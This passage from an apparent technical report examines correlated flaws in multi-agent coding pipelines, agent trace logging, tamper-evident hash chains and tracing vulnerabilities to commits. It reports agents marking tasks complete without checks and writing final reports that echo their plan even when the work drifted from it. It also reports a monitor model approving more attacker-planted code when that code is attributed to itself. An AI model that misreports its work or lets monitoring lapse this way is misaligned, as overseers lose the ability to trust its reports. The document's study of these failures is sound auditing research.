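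Project difficulty doesn't fully explain why failures follow failures in the *FeatureArc* results from the previous section. When Cuadron and Gupta ran the same requests on the original developers' code, failure rates were 9 to 19 percentage points lower than on the broken code. Agents built on their own code almost as successfully as on the developers' code once tests had confirmed it, with a difference of at most 4 points for every model. Later steps in the chain repaired only 14% to 33% of the test failures. The study did not test whether vulnerabilities behave in the same way, but if they do, the step that introduced one may be in the trace of a run months older than the one that produced the release.

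### The same flaw in different frameworks

If four roles share one model, each additional check may catch fewer new flaws than it seems to. Suppose a reviewer misses one flaw in five. Two reviewers whose misses are unrelated would both miss one in 25. If they overlook exactly the same flaws, they would still both miss one in five, and the second review would catch nothing the first had missed.

The silent flaws that Bai and colleagues collected in their first study fit this worry. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven frameworks produced a silent flaw with the same CWE type, and these cases made up 107 of the 170 flaws. On four of those tasks, six frameworks did so. The frameworks organise their agents quite differently, so organisation is unlikely to be the main reason they share these flaws.

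But the result does not show that the shared model was to blame. All the frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, and they also received the same tasks, in nearly the same words, with the same insecure code. The researchers say their design can't separate these influences. Matching CWE types are also weaker evidence than they seem, because if three frameworks fail to repair a path traversal flaw, all three results will contain path traversal, whatever the reason for each failure.

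Separating the model's influence from the task's requires running several models on the same tasks. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026) compares code that five open models wrote for the same security-related prompts. A language model judged whether the code broke any of nine security rules, and the outcome was consistent across all five models on 65.5% of the prompts. This suggests that the task has a large influence of its own, so a different model behind the file service's coder might well have produced the same flaw.

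### Errors that different models share

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program from one specification, to test whether their programs would fail on different inputs. The programs often failed on the same inputs. The new version used coding agents from five product lines, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs planned, 48 passed an entry test and were then tested on a million random inputs.

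If program *i* fails on a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the inputs and all failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is *P*<sub>0</sub> = ∏(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). Writing *P*<sub>1</sub> for the chance that exactly one fails, the expected number of inputs on which two or more fail together is

1,000,000 × (1 − *P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>),

which came to 115. The researchers observed 429. They also compared programs in pairs. Where both programs had at least one failure, 87 of 158 pairs from different product lines failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same line.

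Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification required, but many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. In a pipeline, the plan serves the same purpose as this specification. If part of the plan is difficult or incomplete, agents with different models may make mistakes on that same part.

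Sharing a model adds to the overlap in failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve mostly small or older models on 224 programming problems. If two programs fail *F<sub>i</sub>* and *F<sub>j</sub>* of *T* tests, they would share *F<sub>i</sub>F<sub>j</sub>*/*T* failures on average by chance. Each pair's score is the number of standard deviations by which its actual overlap exceeds that figure. For example, two programs that each fail 5 of 20 tests should share 1.25 failures by chance, so sharing three gives a score of about 2. The average score over all pairs was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases such as maximum sizes. Programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different models, and this difference roughly doubled on edge cases. That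 is discouraging for security because attackers look for unusual inputs.

When several programs voted on each answer, groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when one model had written all five. Voting can still be useful. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, groups of three failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst group failed on 419, presumably because at least two of its members shared a mistake.

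It is less clear whether better models will have more varied weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, mainly from multiple-choice questions, that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that the stronger models in their set failed in more distinctive ways. But when Cuadron and Gupta tested much newer models on the 280 chains they built, all ten agents failed on their first attempt at 16% of the chains. If the agents had failed independently, Cuadron and Gupta would have expected fewer than one such chain. All of these experiments concern functional errors or wrong answers, not how often two models overlook the same vulnerability.

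### Reviewers that share the coder's model

A reviewer that shares the coder's model can still catch some of the flaws the coder missed. The 69.9% recognition rate suggests this, and *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar result. It took 89 pieces of code with formally proven vulnerabilities and asked the model that had written each one to review it for security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. Part of the difference between writing and reviewing therefore comes from what the model is asked, and a same-model reviewer may fail solely because it is never asked about security.

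But both tests used only vulnerable code, so neither measured false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta asked agents to accept or reject finished work without telling them who had written it. The agents were right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They were judging functional correctness, though, and functional mistakes may be harder to recognise than a familiar type of vulnerability.

Models can also be lenient towards their own work. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), they rate an action as safer and more correct when it is attributed to them than when the same action is not. In one setting, this made a monitoring model five times more likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's hidden instruction. A reviewer in a pipeline normally receives the code as another agent's work, which should reduce the bias. Some bias may remain, because the effect was strongest for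 actions the model had actually just produced, and the paper suggests that models somehow recognise their own answers.

The obvious remedy is to use a different model for the reviewer, but the reviewer's ability also matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

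| Coder | No review | Review by Claude | Review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three. GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably, so review could still help when the writer and reviewer shared a model. GPT-5.5 did worse than Claude at reviewing Claude's programs, fixing three and breaking 13.

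Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh conversation, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two different models, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair. The records of the Claude reviews are also incomplete.

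A reviewer with a different model still reads the same repository and the coder's description of the change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best review agent caught 71.9% of known bugs in open-source projects, and that some failures occurred because agents trusted misleading descriptions or code comments. If the coder of the file service had written that its path handling followed the approved invoice service, a reviewer using another company's model could have approved the flawed path handling because it had been approved before.

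## What the record of each agent must contain

To find out whether the coder's description misled the reviewer, an investigator needs a record of the text the reviewer received, because the agent cannot recall the review months later as a human colleague might. The harness, the program that runs an agent's loop and carries out its tool calls, normally produces this record. Researchers call the ordered record of a whole run a trace.

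### One step, field by field

Here is a full record of the reviewer's step in the file service, with invented details. The planner acted in step 1 and the coder in step 2.

| Field | Reviewer's step | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Step 3, reviewer | Which role acted |
| Model and version | Provider, model name, exact release | Whether the coder ran on the same model |
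| Full input context | The instruction "Check that the code completes every task in the plan", the two-item plan, the code and the coder's description of it | What the reviewer had to do, and what it could see |
| Output | "Both tasks are complete. Approved." | What the next agent received |
| Tool calls | Opened `app.py`; the call succeeded and returned the file's text | What the reviewer examined |
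| Time | 14:02:10 to 14:02:31 | Whether the code changed after the review |
| Parent step | Step 2, the coder's submission | Which work led to this step |

If the company had kept only the outputs, the reviewer's entry would read "Both tasks are complete. Approved." A reviewer told to check only for completeness could have written this, and so could one that was also told to look for vulnerabilities but didn't. Only the second would have failed to follow its instructions. Nobody could tell which had approved the code, or whether the reviewer had seen the employee's original request.

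The tool calls matter most for the coder. They would show whether it opened the old invoice service just before writing the vulnerable line.

The model field must contain the exact version, because a general name such as "Claude" can refer to several. *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026) describes a materials-science project whose logs list seven versions of Claude between July and October 2026. Many records lack even the general name. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of agents that worked on GitHub's servers, and the model was missing from 25.3% of them. The session records also often lacked the project's instruction file and the comment that had started the work. These sometimes appeared further down in the log, where they were hard to extract reliably.

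The record must include the parent step because one run can be spread across many files. According to *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), Claude Code writes one transcript for the main session and a separate one for each agent that session delegates work to. One machine in that study held 7 main-session transcripts and 78 transcripts from delegated agents.

The input field should keep the full original text, even if the harness shortens the context during a session. When the text approaches the model's limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, which developers call compaction. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found at least one compaction in 9.7% of 4,265 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The record should keep the summary too, because the model worked from it afterwards. Claude Code files the summary under the role "user",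 with a flag that marks it as a summary. An investigator who overlooked the flag could mistake a sentence written by the model for an instruction from the employee. Five of the nine coding-agent programs in *Compaction Laundering* (2026) also flatten the conversation before they summarise it, which removes the record of who said what.

Most of these fields already exist on developers' machines. By default, Claude Code and Codex save the user's messages, the agent's visible output, and each tool call with its result and time. They also save the model's reasoning, but in encrypted form. Being unable to read it may matter less than it seems, since a model's account of its reasoning is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour.

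### What missing inputs cost

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the inputs help. Its dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, produced 91. The other 44 came from SWE-agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. Captain-Agent and Magentic-One answered research questions, while SWE-agent tried to resolve real GitHub issues.

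The researchers routed every request to the model through a small program that saved the request and the reply. Three experienced developers then independently labelled the responsible component and the step at which failure became inevitable. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The developers settled the uncertain cases together.

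Next, the researchers asked GPT-4o to find the same component and step. In their "agentic" method, the model can list all the outputs and open the input and output of any step. They repeated the test with parts of the record removed. "Metadata" here means the task, the agents' configured prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

| Record available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
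| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither (outputs only) | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Step accuracy fell the most, from 0.30 to 0.17, a loss of 43%. The paper's headline figure of 76% is the same difference expressed as a gain from adding the missing fields. Removing the metadata as well as the inputs made little further difference, probably because the two overlap. An agent's standing instructions appear in its configuration and again in the input to each of its steps. The losses were similar when GPT-4o read the whole trace at once instead of choosing what to open.

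Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, an earlier dataset of 184 failed runs that contains only the agents' outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of the runs, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from those outputs. Some of the dataset's human labels may therefore be guesses, yet other researchers use them to score attribution methods.

All of these failures were visible, and GPT-4o received the correct answer or the test results along with the trace. Without that help, its accuracy on full traces fell to 0.59 for agents and 0.26 for steps. Someone investigating a silent flaw has a vulnerability report but no failed test, so none of these figures applies directly. But inputs may matter even more when the flaw is an omission, because the outputs contain no wrong statement to find. The experiment can't show whether recording the time, the model version or the parent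 step helps, because TraceElephant's schema has no fields for them.

Even with everything available, the method named the wrong step in 70% of the runs. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better, but it would still have to guess at any instruction missing from the record.

### A chain of hashes

A company that expects a claim for damages has a reason to alter its logs. A hash chain makes many alterations detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing one character of the data gives a different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a chained log, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

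*h<sub>i</sub>* = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *e<sub>i</sub>*),

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the content of entry *i*, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two pieces are joined. Three entries from the file service might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner's output: two tasks | 0000 | 7c1a |
| 2 | Instruction to reviewer: check that both tasks are complete | 7c1a | e09b |
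| 3 | Reviewer's output: approved | e09b | 41d6 |

After the leak, someone at the company adds "and that the code is secure" to entry 2 to make the reviewer seem at fault. The hash of the altered entry is now, for example, b583, but the log still gives e09b in entry 2 and as the previous hash in entry 3. Anyone who recomputes the chain finds the break at entry 2. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds a sequence number to each entry so that the check can report a gap in the numbers separately from an altered entry.

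A person who controls the whole log can still falsify it without breaking the chain. They can change entry 2 and recompute every hash from there on, or cut entries off the end, and the chain will still be valid. As *AuditWeave* (2026) points out, guarding against a full rewrite requires a copy of the latest hash in an outside record that nobody can alter. If the customer's auditor had received 41d6 on the day of the release, the rewritten log would end in a different hash and the change would be obvious.

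### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain cannot show that an event is missing if the harness never recorded it. If the harness had not recorded the reviewer's instruction, the approval would have come directly after the planner's output in the log, and the chain would still have been valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

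Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hearsay* whether a hash chain exposes a false record. They gave the coding tool Aider a hash chain over its own record and then made it keep a false one. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

Records can also lose events without any tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, unmodified SWE-agent saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The remaining text read smoothly, so a reader had no reason to suspect a gap.

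The remedy is a second record that the harness does not write. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the harness and the model, and another where the agent starts processes and changes files. Comparing this outside record with the harness's own exposed all 28 falsified runs. They fixed the rules of comparison before testing a further set, in which the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. With only the harness's record, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations, and a panel of people noticed 37%. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

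Numbering the messages also helps, if the agents don't control the recorder. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate recorder that numbers the messages on each channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap. Messages that bypass the recorder still leave no trace.

Whether an incomplete log is good enough depends on what someone wants to prove with it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. One authentic email without an approval refutes the claim if the list of approvals is complete. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the log. In the example, the agent's signed and chained log is valid but lists only three emails, while the company's mail gateway lists four.

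The same holds for the reviewer. Authentic entries are enough to prove that it received the vulnerable code and approved it. But proving that nobody asked it about security requires a record of every message it received, because a single unlogged message could have raised the subject.

### Claims of completion and proof

Even a complete and unaltered log can contain false statements by the agents. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) documents a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude models. Roughly one in four or five of the agent's replies to the user contained a factual error. Tests also caught errors in 14.3% of the code-writing events before the agent committed the code. Those errors appear only in the session logs, not in the project's version history.

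Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, built a system that treats an agent's report of finished work as a claim and looks for separate evidence. They tried a prototype on 45 of one developer's sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent, held between April and October 2026. The sessions contained 20,577 tool calls, and the agent edited code in 893 of its exchanges with the developer.

Soei turns the raw log into a chain of events. Each event has a type, a time, its position in the original log, the session and files involved, and the hashes that link it to the chain. A field for acknowledgement shows whether a requested action succeeded, failed or never finished. Another shows the kind of evidence, for example whether Soei observed the action or the agent merely reported it. A simplified event for a test run looks like this:

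```json
{ "type": "proof", "proof": "test",
  "evidence_class": "observed",
  "ack": { "state": "acknowledged" },
  "subject": { "session": "9a3e...", "activity": "4410..." } }
```

Soei's design treats a task as a claim when an agent marks it complete. The task becomes verified only if a check ran after the last edit, used the changed files, and passed. If a later edit changes the files, the task becomes a claim again.

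The records were good enough to show which edits had taken effect. Of 3,548 requested edits, 40 never succeeded, and a log that recorded only the requests would have listed them as done. The records also showed whether any check had followed the last edit. The software found none in 25.1% of the 893 exchanges. Khan then inspected samples by hand and found that 83.3% of the "no check" labels were right, while 3.3% of the "checked" labels were wrong. The corrected share is

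0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 23.4%,

with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. Of 322 tasks that the agent marked as complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the claim.

The study also shows that session times are a poor substitute for a recorded link between steps. In 24 pairs of sessions, one session read a file that the other had written. A rule that linked two sessions when one started within ten minutes of the other's end found only 6 of these pairs, because the median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. Even the 24 are uncertain, since the prototype matched files by path and could not detect whether the contents had changed in between.

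The prototype detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so it counts a failed test as proof. It also can't detect tests that the developer ran by hand. The percentages come from one developer and one product, so they may not apply to other teams.

A silent flaw can pass tests that were run properly. The tester of the file service ran its tests after the last edit, used the right file and got a pass, so Soei's full design would mark the task as verified, although the service is vulnerable. The researchers say that "verified" does not mean the code is correct. Soei also deletes all prompts and messages before it stores an event, so its log could not show whether anyone had asked the reviewer about security.

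### Summaries in place of logs

Few people want to read a full trace, but a model's summary of it can obscure how the agent made its decisions. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes two test cases for nuclear fusion software that agents helped to write at Idaho National Laboratory. The AI-written summaries of the session logs "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making", and the researchers suggest instructing the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts. They observed this in two cases and did not count what was missing.

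A similar but larger study, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), compared agents' final messages with their tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the actions. Summaries normally leave things out, and most of the omitted actions were probably unimportant. More worryingly, the further an agent's work moved from its original plan, the more closely its message resembled that plan. If a coder skipped a planned security check, its final message might well not show the omission.

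An investigator can still use a summary to find a place in a long trace, provided each statement in the summary links to the original entry and the company keeps that entry.

### Volume, secrets and retention

A system can save space when recording the full input context by storing each piece of text once and giving every step a list of references to the pieces it received. This works because each step repeats most of the text from the step before. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the models received 54.9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of input, of which at most 2.34 billion, or about 4%, were new. The log entries in AgentLogs take up 63 gigabytes, or about 100 kilobytes per session. A second, outside record takes more space. The one that Dai and colleagues built needed at least as much space as the records it checked.

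Secrets are a harder problem than volume. In Khan and Kumar K S's 45 sessions, 1,326 log entries in 16 sessions contained text that looked like a password or access key. Only 44 of these entries were messages from the developer. The rest were messages and tool calls in which the agent had repeated the secrets. If an agent had opened the configuration file, the trace of the file service could easily contain the key to the customer database, and a leak of the trace would do the same damage as the vulnerability.

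Soei's own log contained no such matches, mainly because it leaves out all messages and commands, so this result doesn't show that a filter can make a full trace safe. Filters can also remove evidence. Before releasing TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues deleted local file paths and personal identifiers from the traces. That is sensible for a public dataset, but in a path traversal case the file path may be the evidence. A company could instead encrypt the full trace, restrict who can open it and give most of its staff a filtered copy.

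It is also hard to decide how long to keep the trace. Bhave and colleagues suggest keeping full logs of recent work and compressed or simplified versions of older ones. Compression does no harm, but simplification is risky when a silent flaw may surface months after the release. It would be safer to keep the full trace for as long as customers use that version of the software. According to Zhao and colleagues, the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk AI systems from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

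The company may have to erase personal data sooner, for example when a customer requests it. The chain in *aiAuthZ* stays valid after a text is erased because its hashes cover a fingerprint of each text instead of the text itself. For the file service, such a log would still prove that the reviewer approved the code at 14:02. It would no longer contain the reviewer's instructions, but if the company had saved a copy of them elsewhere, it could check that the copy's fingerprint matches the one in the log.

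## Linking the record to the code that shipped

A full log of a pipeline's run is of little use if an investigator can't find it. The company behind the file service learns of the flaw from a complaint months after the release, when it may hold thousands of session logs. The investigator has to work backwards from the complaint to the repair, then to the lines the repair changed, the commit that introduced those lines, and finally the session and the agent.

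A commit is a saved set of changes in Git, the version-control system that most software projects use. It has an author, a date, a message and an identifier, which Git computes as a hash of the contents. It doesn't identify the agent's session unless someone adds a reference.

### From the repair to an earlier commit

Git's `blame` command prints a file and shows, beside each line, which commit last changed it. For the file service, the output might include these lines, with invented details:

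```
4f2a91c  employee   4 May 2026   name = request.args["name"]
4f2a91c  employee   4 May 2026   path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
b81d07e  employee  11 June 2026  with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as f:
```

The coder made the 4 May commit under the employee's account. In June somebody specified a text encoding in the last line, so `blame` now shows the June commit for that line, although most of it dates from May. The command finds the latest change to a line, which isn't always the one that introduced the flaw.

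Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, built an automatic search on this kind of lookup. Researchers now call it SZZ, after their initials. It has four steps:

1. Find the repair, by searching commit messages for bug numbers and checking each match against the bug database.
2. Compare the file before and after the repair, and list the old lines that the repair changed or deleted.
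3. Look up which commit last touched each of those lines before the repair.
4. Set aside any commit made after someone reported the bug, since it can't have caused what the report describes.

In the paper's own example, someone reports a bug on 3 April 2003, and the repair touches three old lines of a file:

| Old line | Last changed on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (a division by zero) | 12 February 2003 | Likely origin |
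| 40 | 23 May 2003 | Set aside: later than the report |
| 60 | 10 June 2003 | Set aside: later than the report |

The method still keeps a late commit if there is other evidence against it, such as when the commit was an earlier, incomplete fix for a bug.

Step 1 depends on what developers happen to type. One message in the Eclipse project mentioned bug 53784, but its description matched bug 53284, so the developer had apparently mistyped a digit. Śliwerski and colleagues could link 47% of fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% in Mozilla to a commit.

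Steps 2 and 3 can pick up harmless changes. If a repair also corrects a comment, SZZ would trace the comment too. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) describes a later version that ignores comments and blank lines. The paper also tests the method against repairs in which developers had named the commit that introduced the bug. Leith notes that SZZ also tends to flag commits that only reformatted the code or that mixed several unrelated changes. Some newer versions use a language model to choose among the candidates.

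### Repairs that only add lines

SZZ assumes that the faulty change added some lines and that the repair removes them. An omission may leave no such lines. The company could repair the file service like this, where a plus sign marks a new line:

```diff
     path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
+    base = os.path.realpath(BASE)
+    if os.path.commonpath([base, os.path.realpath(path)]) != base:
+        abort(404)
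     with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as f:
```

This repair only adds lines, so step 2 produces an empty list and the search ends. The repair shown in the first section replaced the line that joins the path, so SZZ would correctly return the commit of 4 May. Both repairs block the stranger's request, but whether SZZ works depends on how the repair is written.

*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), which tests SZZ on the history of the Linux kernel, examines cases like this, which it calls "ghost commits". *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) notes that SZZ often fails on vulnerabilities when the fix doesn't directly overlap with the commit that introduced the flaw. It also finds that earlier evaluations mostly used early versions of SZZ, few projects, and limited or unverified data. The accuracy figures from those evaluations are a poor guide to how often SZZ would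 find the origin of a vulnerability written by an agent.

Omissions were the most common type of silent flaw in the first study by Bai and colleagues, but SZZ could still trace some of them. About half left a dangerous call in the code, and a repair that replaces the call gives SZZ a line to trace. A repair that only adds lines is more likely when nothing in the code indicated the missing control, as in the file service.

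An investigator can run `blame` on the lines around the new check instead. In the file service, the line above the check leads to the right commit, but the line below leads to the change of encoding in June. It is safer to read the function's whole history with `git log -L` and look for the first version in which a user's text could reach the disk unchecked. Leith built a tool on this command and used it to trace blocks of code in the 21,000-line program by Claude back to the user instructions behind them. The tool needed an extra step for code that had moved between files, because Git's tracking of renamed files misses such moves. It also needed the full session transcripts, which few projects publish.

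Some flaws do not come from a faulty commit. Suppose only one employee could reach the file service at first. If the company later opened it to the internet by changing a network setting, the service would become dangerous without any change to its code.

Even a correct `blame` result identifies only the commit with the vulnerable line, which in the file service is the coder's commit. The planner wrote no code, so `blame` can't show its omission. To trace the flaw to the planner, the investigator has to get from the commit to the agents' sessions.

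### Marks on commits

Some agents mark their commits. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), they usually add themselves as co-author in a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message. Less often, the agent appears in the author field, as if it were a developer with its own account. A message with three trailers might look like this:

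```
Add service that returns monthly reports

Spec: file-service.md
Agent: Claude Code
Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

The `Spec` and `Agent` trailers follow a convention from the student projects in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026). `Spec` names the specification that the commit implements, and the study checked whether students had committed that specification before the code. `Agent` names the tool, or "none" if a person did the work. For the file service, `Spec` would be the most useful of the three trailers because it links the vulnerable line to the two-item plan. `Co-Authored-By` shows only that Claude took part, and if the same tool filled all four roles, the trailer would look the same whichever role made the commit.

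A mark is good evidence that an agent was involved. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) inspected 500 commits that a search for marks had classified as agent work, and all 500 classifications were correct. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the code. Claude Code adds its trailer by default, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes, but users can replace it with any text, according to *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026). The latter paper also reports that Cursor lets users switch its trailer off, and that Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. Two identical sessions could therefore leave different marks if an update came between them.

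Claude Code mostly appears as a co-author and seldom has its own account, so anyone who searches only for accounts will miss most of its work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that using only one detection method can undercount an agent by as much as 30 times. It argues for a standard trailer for AI work, like the "Signed-off-by" line that many projects already use.

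### How squashing and copying detach the marks

Ordinary Git operations can separate a mark from the code it describes. Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one. Suppose the coder made one commit with a trailer, the tester made another, and the employee corrected a few lines by hand in a third. If the employee writes a new message for the squashed commit, the trailers may disappear. If they remain, they also cover the lines the employee wrote.

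Sometimes the mark is on the pull request but not on any commit. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found 331 more commits by including marks on pull requests, a 24% increase over messages and accounts alone. But a marked pull request may also contain human work, so the mark doesn't show who wrote a particular line.

Git also creates a new commit with a different identifier when a developer amends a commit, moves it onto a newer version of the project, or copies it to another branch. A session log that recorded the old identifier then refers to a commit that is missing from the released history.

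Copied code leaves even less evidence of its origin. If the coder had copied its path handling from the old invoice service, `blame` would normally attribute those lines to the coder's new commit. Git can optionally search other files for the source of copied lines, but the text has to match, and an agent that copies a pattern usually changes the names. In that case, the record of which files the coder opened is better evidence.

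### An audit of 2,778 commits

Counting how much agent work goes unmarked is difficult because it requires knowing the true author of every commit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository where this was known. Language-model sessions generated every commit and all 126,367 lines of a proof from quantum complexity theory, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

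| What Git shows | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's account as author | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person's account as author, an agent as co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
| A person's account as author, no agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |
| All commits | 2,778 | 100% |

Only 788 commits (28.4%) carried any agent mark. Anyone who relied on these marks would credit people with more than 70% of the project, though people had written none of its Lean code. Marks were missing because, early in the project, agents ran on the researchers' own computers and used the Git accounts already set up there, not because anyone had tried to hide the agents' work. The team gave the agents separate accounts and trailers only later.

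In the project's code reviews, agents also used people's accounts to post 782 replies to review comments, so a person appears to be answering the reviewer. In a liability dispute, that could make it look as if an employee had considered and dismissed a warning.

A mark can also include the agent's role. In the same project, repair agents put a tag such as `claude-review-fix` in the first line of their commit messages, and a script stopped the automatic repairs after five tagged commits in a row. The 28.4% figure comes from a single project that changed its setup along the way and may not apply to a company that configured its agents properly from the start.

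### Guessing the author without a mark

If the marks are missing, the commit itself may still contain clues that an agent wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed all agent marks, and trained programs to tell agent commits from human ones. The best program ranked a random agent commit above a random human commit 85.9% of the time. But only 5.9% of the commits were by agents, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced more false flags than correct ones. For every program, at most 33.2% of the commits it flagged carried an agent label.

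The real precision may be somewhat higher, because the study counted every commit without a recognised mark as human, so some of the apparent false alarms could be unmarked agent work. Still, the programs are too unreliable for deciding who wrote a particular commit. Most of the signal came from message length and the size of the change. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had 73 words and people's had 10, but a developer can remove that difference by asking for shorter messages. The programs also did worse on agents they hadn't seen in training.

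*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much better result, an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 97.2%, but on an easier task. Its program identified which of five agents had submitted a pull request. A whole pull request contains more text than a single commit, and the program didn't have to find a few agent commits among many human ones. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that makers of coding agents should record authorship at the time of the commit, because detection can't recover it afterwards.

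### Published vulnerabilities attributed to AI tools

Researchers can combine tracing repairs with searching for marks to count the vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had found 78 in advisories from May 2025 onwards. It rated 43 of them high or critical.

The Radar starts from public security advisories and looks for the commit that repaired each vulnerability. It then uses an SZZ-style search to find the commits that introduced the affected lines, and checks them for the marks of 40 AI tools. A language model infers the cause of the vulnerability from the repair, then judges whether each marked commit introduced the flaw or only touched the same file.

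One of the 78 closely resembles the flaw in the file service. OpenClaw, a program that can exchange messages through chat services, put text from outside into the path of a temporary file, so an attacker could write outside the intended folder. The Radar attributes the flaw to Claude Code but doesn't identify a session or show whether a plan had left out the check.

The count is probably far too low as a measure of all vulnerabilities that AI tools have introduced. Vibe Security Radar had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% of them, about 11,200, came with a repair it could trace. It also lists unmarked AI code and closed-source software among the things it can't cover. In a repository like the one Lu and colleagues audited, it would miss more than two thirds of the agents' commits. Repairs that only add a check give `blame` no line to trace, so omissions are probably missing from the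 count more often than other flaws.

Errors in the other direction are possible too. The tracing can lead to the wrong commit, and the model that judges the cause can accept that commit. A marked commit can also contain human work.

The monthly figures rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Agents were writing more code, which may explain much of the rise, but a few projects can also change numbers this small. Five of the ten most recent entries on the Radar's page in late March concerned OpenClaw. Eight of the ten named Claude Code, which marks its commits by default, so the list doesn't show that Claude Code writes less secure code than its competitors.

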